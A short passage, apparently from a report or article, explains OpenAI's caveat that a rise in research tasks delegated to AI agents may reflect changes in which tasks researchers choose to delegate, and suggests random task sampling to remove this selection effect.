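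OpenAI warns against reading the increase as purely a gain in capability, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures understate progress if researchers delegated harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned which tasks to keep for themselves. Giving the same agents a random sample of all the researchers' tasks, including those nobody would normally delegate, would remove this selection effect.
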